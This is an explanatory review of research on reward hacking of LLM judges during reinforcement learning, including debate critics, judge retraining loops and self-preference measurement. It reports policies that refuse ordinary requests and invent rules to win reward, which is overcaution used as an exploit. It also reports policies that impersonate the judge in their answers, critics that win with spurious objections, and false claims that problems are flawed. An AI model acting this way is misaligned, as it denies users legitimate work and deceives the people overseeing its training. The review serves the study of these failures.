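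Training mostly made the policy more consistent, but an operator watching the training data could easily have mistaken these runs for successes. The accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from about 0.50 to 0.72. Before training, the policy's random samples often missed problems that it could solve by always choosing the most probable next word. In the four pairs that Wang checked after 50 steps, training had made random samples more accurate but had no detectable effect on the answers the policy gave when it always chose the most probable word. Training with gold rewards had the same effect at that stage.

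The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent, ordinary-looking solutions. In a sample of 220, the first error was usually a wrong plan (127 answers) or an arithmetic slip (54). The accepted wrong answers were no longer than the rejected ones, so length bias does not explain the result. Wang also had Llama 3.2 3B grade the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. Llama rarely accepted those that the smallest Qwen judge had accepted, but it did accept some that the two larger judges had.

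Some gold labels are wrong, because software extracted the final answers and some policies changed their answer format during training. Of 300 checked answers that judges had accepted but the gold labels marked wrong, 17 were correct. Twelve of the 17 were among the 50 checked answers for the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so Wang's main figures overstate the hacking in that pair. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking all the numbers.

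### Better judges were harder to exploit

To compare judges with different starting error rates, Wang calculated how much of the remaining room for false positives the policy had used up:

h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, h reached about 0.82. Across the 12 pairs, h late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's starting AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also harder to exploit.

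AUC is only a rough guide to the final value of h. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly identical AUCs on the smaller policy's answers, but h ended at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.67 for Llama. It also varied widely among judges of similar size. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, h was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

Wang looked for a better predictor that an operator could calculate before training. The best candidate correlated with h at 0.95 in the first eight pairs, but on three new judges it ordered only two of the three pairs of judges correctly. AUC ordered all three judges correctly, although a random predictor would do that one time in six.

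### A weaker judge, with and without a critic

Google DeepMind researchers studied much more capable models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

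In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward r was the share of votes in favour. In debate training, the policy model also played a critic, which wrote an objection to the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r, the share of votes against the answer. Training updated the model in both roles and left the judge fixed. Debate here gives the policy a better reward signal, unlike debate among judges, which is used to settle a verdict.

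| Training reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training reached 72.6 with the judge alone, 74.7 with the critic added, and 77.3 with gold rewards, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, and had only one run with gold rewards.

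Debate helped more after accuracy had peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy then declined while the reward continued to rise, but debate kept accuracy near its peak for many more training steps. Operators usually train against a judge because they lack gold labels, so they cannot see where accuracy peaks and may train past that point.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. The correlation fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate. In the baseline, the policy learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or another participant, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the policy did not learn to write such comments, though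 it still skipped steps and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, its objections became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The main experiments therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward if it wrote more. This kept training stable, but the objections may be too short to explain subtle mistakes. A study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, found that debate training raised accuracy but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

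Instructions to be honest did not keep the critic honest either. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to attack them because the reward favoured attacks. A critic trained on solutions with gold labels soon learned to tell right from wrong, but was much slower to learn how to convince the judge, which is also part of its task.

Other changes to the training setup were less successful. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it to score one at a time. Breaking solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using critics that did not learn alongside the policy was no better than using no critic.

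Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. The gap between rewards on training and validation problems was much smaller with a judge than with gold rewards. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few exploitable training problems could affect a policy's behaviour on many problems.

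Debate takes more compute than using the judge alone. Only half of each training batch improved the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable. They have tested debate only on problems with checkable answers, and a critic's false objections may be harder to reject on questions of taste or values.

### Does the gap between policy and judge set the pace?

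Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If so, an operator needs a stronger judge for each stronger policy. Another possibility is that the judge's own quality matters, however strong the policy is. In that case, an operator could use one good enough judge for several generations of policies.

Wang designed the experiment to separate the two explanations. The capability gap is

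gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. A larger gap means a stronger judge relative to the policy, so hacking should take longer if the gap sets the pace. The gap was 2.40 when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge graded the smaller policy, and 1.49 when the 7-billion-parameter judge graded the larger one. Yet h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first case and 90 in the second. Another comparison that Wang had chosen in advance also went against the gap explanation.

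Twelve pairs are too few to settle the question. With only two policies, the gap is the logit of AUC minus one of two constants, so it is closely tied to the judge's quality. The time until h reached 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap and 0.51 with AUC, but both intervals included zero. The interval for the difference between the correlations started at 0.00. The pairs also share policies and judges, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

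Wang's results are little evidence about judges weaker than the policy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other pair, Qwen3 0.6B judged the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but it solved almost as many problems as the policy did (58.5% compared with 61%). Hacking was no faster with this judge than with Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the two judges came from different model generations.

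Kenton and colleagues tested the range that Wang largely left out. Their judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, while the policy solved at least 72.6%. When they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. This could be because the judge was worse or because its disadvantage relative to the policy was larger, since the change affected both. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a single objection.

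The two studies are therefore compatible. The gap may matter little while the judge is stronger and become important once the policy overtakes it. Testing this would require several judges and policies, with some judges weaker than the policies and some stronger. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran experiments in creative writing, varying the sizes of both the policy and the reward model that judged it from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A major machine-learning conference rejected their paper. According to Wang, they found that the size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was far larger than the policy.

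### Do judges that reason give better rewards?

Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict often do better on tests of judging. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges also provide better rewards for tasks without checkable answers, such as writing. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the source of gold labels. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges.

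The table compares the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect), with what happened to the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b.

| Fixed judge | Agreement | Score from gpt-oss-120b during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
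| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted a judge's value in training. The 4B judge with copied reasoning had almost the same agreement as the 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone, but training against them gave very different results. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented hacking.

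The rising scores from gpt-oss-120b did not reflect real quality. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented a rule against them and added text praising the refusal. When asked for an essay on personal habits, for example, the policy refused, and gpt-oss-120b rated the refusal as correct and suggested the highest score. Changing the judge's instructions to target this strategy did not stop it from working.

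The score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which is consistent with the policy learning an effective strategy late in training. A shorter experiment could have made the reasoning judges look safer than they were.

A different judge, GPT-4.1, made the same mistake on another benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2 (a later version of Arena-Hard). It compared the Llama 3.1 8B policy's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with answers designed to mislead the judge. The other two policies trained with pointwise reasoning judges did not score as high on the benchmark.

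Copying the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b may have made the smaller judges share its weaknesses. A policy that learned to fool the small judge would then also fool the large one. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits the finding that policies trained against judges without the copied reasoning learned strategies that gpt-oss-120b rejected. Evaluators should therefore check a trained policy with human readers or correct answers as well as a second judge.

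Other work also finds that a reasoning judge's advantage can disappear in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a study in which reasoning reward models did better than non-reasoning ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison but cautions that its reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained differently, so it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

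### Judging computer use

Judges can also reward agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on tasks in the Chrome browser, presentation software and an operating system. They compared three model-based judges with the tasks' own rules, which check whether the computer ended up in the required state.

During training, both the judge and the rules graded every attempt. The table shows results for the Qwen3-VL-8B policy, averaged over the three kinds of task. The first two columns of figures show changes over 75 training steps. Test success is the average of five evaluations run during training, in which the rules graded attempts at separate tasks.

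| Reward | Change in judge's pass rate | Change in rule-based pass rate | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | – | +16.0 points | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 points | +5.1 points | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 points | +5.0 points | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 points | +9.5 points | 31.6% |

During training, CUAJudge's pass rate rose 25 points more than the rule-based pass rate, going from 7 points below it to 18 points above. OS-Themis showed little sign of being hacked, with a difference of only 2.9 points, but policies trained with it did no better on the test.

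Some of CUAJudge's 25-point difference could come from mistakes in the rules. On a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, Wan and colleagues compared the rules with another judge, built on OpenAI's Codex, and found 71 disagreements. A person who did not know which verdict came from which method agreed with the Codex judge in 48 of them. But the same rules confirmed most of SeekJudge's increase, so rule errors alone are unlikely to explain the much larger difference for CUAJudge.

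SeekJudge uses a small model to search an agent's screenshots for evidence, then combines several scores into a reward. Averaged over two policies and three kinds of task, training with this reward led to a test success rate 3.3 points higher than training with the rules (standard error 1.15 points). The lead for Qwen3-VL-8B alone was only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. SeekJudge had some help from gold labels, because the researchers fitted its scoring formula to the rules' grades for about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies. In one test without this help, it still beat the rules by 6.1 points.

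These results make a fixed judge look more useful as a reward than Wang's do, but Wan and colleagues trained for only 75 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, misleading answers rose sharply only after several hundred steps.

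## Does retraining the judge during training help?

Retraining a judge can correct the errors that a policy has learned to exploit. The evidence for this is strongest when the new labels come from people, checkable answers or a stronger model. A judge retrained on its own verdicts can start to give higher scores without becoming more accurate.

### How the loop works

The operator repeats four steps:

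1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Obtain labels for those answers.
3. Retrain the judge on the new labels, usually together with older ones.
4. Train the policy against the new judge, starting from the original model, the latest policy or something in between.

The answers need to come from the current policy because training changes which mistakes are common. In the earlier example, persuasive wrong answers made up 5% of the model's output before training and 38% after training with β = 0.05. A sample of 1,000 answers would therefore contain about 50 of them before training and about 380 after.

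Suppose the retrained judge learns to score these answers at 0.5 instead of 1.0. Training again from the starting model with the same β then brings accuracy close to 100%. But the judge may overrate other mistakes that were too rare to appear in its training data. If 0.1% of the starting model's answers contained such a mistake and scored 1.0, they would make up about 1% of the policy's answers at β = 0.05 and 20% at β = 0.02. The operator would then need another round of retraining to correct the judge.

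Four studies ran this loop in different ways. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a new reward model in each round. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained the policy and the reward model side by side on mathematics problems. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced the Meta-Rewarding method mentioned earlier, in which one model fills every role. *VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models for driving and robot navigation with a judge that human experts help revise.

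| Study | When the judge changes | Source of new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Between rounds | A larger reward model standing in for people |
| Hong and colleagues | At every training step | A rule-based answer checker and an assistant model |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Between rounds | The model itself |
| Zhou and colleagues | Between rounds, when progress stalls | Human experts |

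### Four rounds with simulated people

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one. The researchers used these choices as gold labels to train a much smaller reward model, which had 70 million parameters in the main experiments. They then trained the policy against the small model for 6,000 steps. They repeated most setups eight times.

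They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all labels pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, average score, lowest score, or a model with averaged weights | Little difference with the small reward models |
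| Start of policy training | Original model, latest policy, or a mixture of their weights | The original model was the most reliable |

The paper plots the gold scores against the KL distance from the original model. After a single round, the gold score became negative once the distance passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances with all three ways of combining labels, provided the policy restarted from the original model. Pooling helped most clearly at distances between 50 and 200. The zero point of the gold score is arbitrary, so the difference between the curves matters more than the sign.

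Most methods gained little after the third round. The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores narrowed but did not close. In every round, the gap widened again once the policy had moved far from the original model.

Pooling gave the fourth reward model four times as many labels as the first, so some of its advantage could come from having more data. But retraining also helped when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 prompts, which suggests that labels on the current policy's answers help even without a larger dataset. That setup had only four repetitions. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 prompts answered by the original policy, which would have shown how much of pooling's extra benefit came from the amount of data.

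A better judge did not repair a policy that had already exploited a worse one. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model improved every round with the same label-sampling method. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to choose from.

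Mixing the latest policy's weights with those of its starting point gave steady improvement on average, but did not fix the worst runs. This method worked better with a 160-million-parameter reward model, as did averaging the scores of all the reward models or taking the lowest score, which came close to the results of pooling the labels. Restarting from the original model is safer, but it discards any useful skills the policy gained in earlier rounds.

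These models are tiny by current standards, and the labels were more consistent than human labels would be. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored the final results, so the gold score cannot reveal errors that the smaller models learned from that model.

### Updating the judge at every step

Cooper retrains the reward model throughout training instead of in rounds. For each question, the policy writes 16 answers and the reward model scores them using a reference answer. Training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Cooper then updates the reward model on one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, widening the gap between their scores as in ordinary reward-model training.

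The correct answer comes from the policy, and a program called Math-Verify identifies it by comparing final answers with the reference. In a test on 1,098 answers, 96% of those that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it recognised only 63% of the correct ones, mainly because it could not read unusual formats. It is therefore a good source of correct examples, though rather strict as a judge. To get an incorrect example, an assistant model rewrites the correct solution to end in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the answer no longer matches the reference. If this fails, the reward model skips the question.

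Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper gives averages of 54.9% for the Qwen model before training and 38.9% after training with the fixed reward model, but the five scores it reports average 54.6% and 29.2%. The fixed reward model therefore did more damage than the paper claims. Its accuracy on the test set was 89.4%, which is respectable by ordinary standards, but the policy learned to exploit it. The policy's reward approached the maximum at about the time its accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed. With Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5.

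Updating the reward model prevented a severe failure, but the result was only half a point better than using Math-Verify alone, and the paper gives no margin of error for that difference. An operator who already has a reliable answer checker may gain little from adding a reward model, whether fixed or retrained. Cooper would be more useful where a checker can confirm some correct answers but misses many others.

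The comparison with the fixed reward model also does not isolate the effect of updating, because only Cooper received new information from Math-Verify throughout training. A fairer control would be a fixed model trained beforehand on a similar number of extra pairs.

Another weakness, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method depends on the assistant. The assistant was a copy of the policy's starting model, and the mistakes it inserts need not resemble the ones the policy uses to fool the judge. They were good enough here, but if a policy found a subtler exploit, the method might do nothing to stop it.

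### A model that judges its own judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tried to do without outside labels. Llama 3 8B first learned to judge from answers that people had ranked. In each of four rounds, it then wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer eleven times on a five-point scale. DPO trained it to prefer the shortest of the answers with average scores near the top over the longest of those near the bottom, to stop answers from growing longer.

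To train the model as a judge, the method used the answer whose eleven scores varied most. The same model compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and the highest- and lowest-ranked judgments became a training pair for DPO.

On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 model as judge, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A Self-Rewarding baseline, which trained only the model's answering, reached 35.5% with the same length control. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on self-judged answers, and training the model's judging added a few points at most.

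The model's judging improved less clearly. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the model's choice of its best and worst answers 64.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the baseline. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the model matched the labels 57.4% of the time and the baseline 53.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Agreement with people's rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

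The model became biased when comparing judgments. It preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, its preference for the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. The researchers used judging examples only in the first two rounds and said the order bias was an obstacle to using them in the third. The judge still changed after that because it shared its weights with the policy.

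An outside judge can do worse than the model being trained. When a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the answers for the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model being trained chose them. The researchers suspect that the larger judge favoured long answers.

A later survey by Silva and colleagues describes methods that evaluate a judge's decisions as promising, but lists biases shared by models as one of the unsolved problems. In the 2024 experiment, for example, the same model made the original judgments and decided which were best, so a preference for high scores could grow stronger without any new evidence about the answers.

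### Experts in the loop

VeriFine gets that evidence from human experts. In its main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy watches video of a road, explains what is happening and chooses a path. Claude Opus 5 grades the explanation and the choice against a rubric. Opus is too slow and expensive to grade every answer in training, so a 2-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce its scores and supplies the reward.

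When the policy stops improving, software selects recent answers on which the judge is uncertain or inconsistent, or where a wrong grade could do the most harm. Experts score these cases. An AI agent then proposes changes to the rubric, tests them against the experts' scores and keeps the ones that help. When the agent can't improve the rubric any further, it returns the disputed cases to the experts with the judge's reasons. The experts may accept the judge's verdict, correct part of it, clarify the rubric or change their own scores. Old cases stay in the set to ensure that fixing new errors doesn't bring back old ones.

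The first round's small judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human judgments on that round's test cases, but only 0.07 on harder cases added later. After the revision, the correlation on the harder cases was 0.74. The old cases, like old anchors, could not have revealed this weakness. However, the fall from 0.72 to 0.07 probably exaggerates how outdated the judge had become, because the method is designed to find cases that the current judge handles badly.

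Claude Opus 5 also agreed better with people after its rubric was revised, with the correlation rising from 0.67 to 0.85. The improvement therefore did not come only from switching to a newer model.

When experts can change their scores, a persuasive but wrong explanation from the judge could raise agreement without improving accuracy. Zhou and colleagues froze the labels on their test cases and did not use them to revise the rubric, so this is less likely to account for the results.

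### Does a changing judge make training unstable?

Retraining the judge changes the reward the policy is trained on, so the policy may never converge. Some training algorithms also learn to predict the reward, and those predictions become outdated when the judge changes.

Wolf and colleagues discuss the problem using the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence what they predict. Let D(φ) be the answers that a policy gives after training against a judge with weights φ. The judge is stable if

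φ = argmin over φ′ of E[ℓ(y; φ′)], with answers y drawn from D(φ),

where ℓ measures the judge's error on a labelled answer. Retraining a stable judge on the answers it has encouraged would therefore produce the same judge again. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches this point if ℓ meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes in the judge cause only small changes in the answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates the last condition, because a slight change in the reward can lead to a very different policy.

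Theory therefore does not guarantee stability, but the experiments do not show that changing the judge is itself harmful. The failures in the simulated rounds came from continuing with a damaged policy, and restarting avoided them. Cooper changed the judge at every step, and training remained stable for ten passes through the data.

Hong and colleagues also report that their reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% throughout training. This shows that the updates did not damage the model's general ability to judge, but it is not evidence that they prevented hacking. A fixed reward model's accuracy on the same test set would stay constant even while the policy was exploiting the model.

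*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports the clearest instability, with the judge's scores moving towards the top of the scale. This supports freezing a judge when the only alternative is to train it on its own verdicts, but it is a weaker argument against retraining with outside labels.

### Which change caused the improvement?

Retraining the judge makes a policy's reward hard to interpret. In the earlier example, training with β = 0.05 gave the policy an accuracy of 62% and an average score of 0.94. If the retrained judge scores the persuasive wrong answers at 0.5, the same policy's average score falls to 0.75. Training against that judge then raises accuracy to nearly 100% and the average score to 0.90. An operator who compared only the final rewards of the two rounds would see a fall from 0.94 to 0.90 and might conclude that the policy had got worse.

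Scores can also rise when the answers have not improved. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's average score for the original Llama model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The model writing those answers had not changed, so the increase came from drift in the judge.

Even with a reliable measure of the policy, its progress may have several causes. VeriFine controls for extra training by starting each round's policy from the same model and training it for the same number of steps. But the judge also chooses the training examples, so revising the judge changes both the data and the reward. In a comparison that kept the reward judge fixed, choosing the examples with the judge instead of at random raised the policy's score from 64.0 to 67.7 out of 100. This 3.7-point gain is almost as large as the 4.3-point gain between the first and third rounds,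 which could therefore have come from better examples, better rewards or both.

An operator could separate these causes by training two policies on the same examples, one with the old judge and one with the new. This is expensive, but it needs only one extra training run.

### Can the policy and the judge settle on the same errors?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that policies and judges that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This could happen if the new labels contain the same error as the judge. Retraining then won't correct the error, so a judge can be stable and still inaccurate.

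Collecting more human labels will also not teach the judge to reject persuasive wrong answers if people cannot recognise that they are wrong. The risk is greater when one model fills every role, because no other model or person is there to notice the errors.

Direct evidence is limited. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's preference for high scores grew during training, which shows that retraining a judge in this way can strengthen a bias. The policy still kept improving in GPT-4's evaluations, so the bias did not stop it from learning. However, GPT-4 might have shared some of the judge's preferences, and the experiment had no human ratings of the final policies to rule this out.

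VeriFine gives some reason for optimism. Its first judge was almost useless on the harder cases, and the experts' labels corrected much of that. But the method finds such cases partly by looking for uncertain or inconsistent verdicts, so it could miss an error that the judge makes confidently every time.

### Changing the judge less often

A common compromise is to keep the judge fixed within a round and revise it between rounds. The policy then has a steady target, and the operator knows which version of the judge produced each reward. *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with criteria from experts, keeps its criteria fixed during each training run. Between runs, experts sort disagreements with the judge by cause: a bad answer from the policy, a mistake by the judge, a flawed rubric for that question, or a defect in the general criteria. Retraining the judge on corrected verdicts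 would not fix the last two, which require changes to the rubric or the criteria.

The operator also has to decide when a round should end. VeriFine compares the change in the training judge's score, ΔR, with the change in a separate evaluator's score, ΔP. It looks for a lack of progress in ΔP over several checks, or a large value of

G = |ΔR − ΔP|.

A large G can mean that the policy is exploiting the judge. For example, if the reward rises by 8 points and the separate score by 1, G is 7. G is informative only if the two scores have comparable scales.

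Another option is to develop the judge first and then freeze it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), experts grade a sample of rewritten search queries once, and their grades become a rubric with a weight for each criterion. The policy starts training only after a test shows that the rubric can distinguish the experts' preferred rewrites from ordinary ones. This is cheaper than repeated labelling and keeps the reward on one scale. But the test uses queries written before training, so it cannot reveal mistakes that become common only once the policy starts optimising. The paper recommends that experts periodically grade new samples because the rubric may not suit the wider range of queries.

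Any threshold needs rechecking after the judge changes. Suppose a judge's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for good answers and on 1 for bad ones. With a pass mark of 2, the judge passes 84% of good answers and 16% of bad ones. If retraining adds one point to every score, the judge still ranks answers in the same order, but the old pass mark lets through 98% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. Raising the pass mark to 3 restores the original rates. The operator can find the right pass mark by scoring a labelled sample with the new judge.

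The reward model in Cooper could shift in this way, because its updates depend only on the difference between two scores. In one test, Hong and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 to turn its scores into passes and fails. Average accuracy was 57.9%, almost the same as with the full scores, so any shift in that experiment probably did little harm. A shift could do more harm in a longer run or with a larger change to the judge.

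### Measuring progress across rounds

Comparing policies from different rounds, like comparing models on a benchmark, requires scoring them all with the same judge, preferably one that supplied none of their rewards. Zhou and colleagues did this with a fixed evaluator that compares each answer with a human-written reference. They also scored every policy with the final version of the training judge. The last column of the table shows the average distance between the policy's chosen path and the human driver's, so lower is better.

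| Policy | Fixed evaluator | Final training judge | Distance from driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6 | 68.1 | 2.139 m |
| After round 1 | 67.3 | 77.5 | 2.177 m |
| After round 2 | 70.6 | 79.6 | 2.139 m |
| After round 3 | 71.6 | 83.1 | 2.117 m |

Both judges' scores improved in every round, but in the third the policy gained 3.5 points from the judge used to train it and only 1.0 from the fixed evaluator. The policy could have partly overfitted to its training judge. Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the training judge can give credit for safe choices that differ from the reference. The table alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

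The distance from the driver's path, which can be measured without a judge model, showed a smaller improvement. It got slightly worse in the first round, and after the third it was only about two centimetres better than before training. Distance is an imperfect measure of good driving, because a sensible driver could have taken another path. Still, the result suggests that the policy's explanations improved much more than its choice of path.

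A policy trained directly against the fixed evaluator scored 67.7 on it, below the third-round policy's 71.6. This makes it less likely that the third-round policy did well merely by exploiting the evaluator. The evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgments on the judge test cases. The evaluator also helped determine when the training judge was revised, so it was not completely separate from development, although the final scores came from different driving scenes.

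The same approach gave similar results in robot navigation, where the policy's score rose from 68.1 to 77.6. There the judge only selected examples for the policy to imitate and gave no rewards, so the policy had less opportunity to adapt to the judge's errors.

Several outside judges can replace a single evaluator. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* used a panel of models from other families and found that the panel's scores rose with the training reward. The paper treats this as a sign of genuine quality. The result is good evidence that the policy was not exploiting a weakness unique to the training judge, but weaker evidence that it was not exploiting errors many models share, like the ones that let Liu and colleagues' policies fool GPT-4.1.

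Gold labels on a fresh sample of answers from each round are the best protection against shared errors. If a policy is right about 70% of the time, the operator needs roughly 650 labelled answers per round to measure a change in accuracy to within five percentage points. Using the same questions in every round usually reduces that number, because differences in question difficulty then cancel out. The operator should keep those questions and their labels out of the judge's training data.

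## How is a judge's preference for its own answers measured?

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early study of the subject, describes it as a model scoring its own outputs above texts that people consider equally good. Because a judge's own answers may actually be better than the others, researchers need some estimate of answer quality to measure self-preference. They also need to separate it from general leniency, because a judge may overrate every answer.

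### Quality, leniency and self-preference

Suppose a judge scores its own answers and other models' answers from 1 to 10, and both sets also have gold scores.

| Answers | Judge's average | Gold average | Judge minus gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 8.0 | 7.6 | +0.4 |
| Other models' | 7.2 | 7.0 | +0.2 |

The judge gives its own answers 0.8 points more than the others, but they really are 0.6 points better. It overrates other models' answers by 0.2, which is a reasonable estimate of its general leniency. Its own answers get 0.4 more than they deserve, so after subtracting the leniency, 0.2 is left as self-preference:

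(8.0 − 7.6) − (7.2 − 7.0) = 0.2.

The simplest measure is the raw gap of 0.8. Leniency doesn't affect this gap because it raises both averages, but the gap also grows if the judge's own answers are better, which isn't bias. Comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with the gold scores gives 0.4, which accounts for quality but includes leniency. The double subtraction removes the effects of both quality and leniency, provided the judge is equally lenient towards good and bad answers. If it is more lenient towards good ones, a strong model will seem to favour itself even if it doesn't.

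### Gold verdicts on pairs of answers

Leniency is less of a problem when a judge picks the better of two answers, because adding the same amount to both leaves the choice unchanged. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use this in their DBG score, which is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus their win rate in gold verdicts. If δ is the real difference in quality and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, then

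DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)],

where σ is the logistic function, as in reward models. The formula assumes that the judge has no bias about the other answer. If it dislikes the other model's style, that also raises the DBG score.

In one of their comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of cases, but the gold verdicts gave those answers a win rate of 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. Without the gold verdicts, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of cases. The gold verdicts came from three other models, whose combined choice matched people's on 74 of 100 pairs. With 500 prompts per dataset and imperfect gold verdicts, a DBG score of two or three points in either direction is weak evidence of bias.

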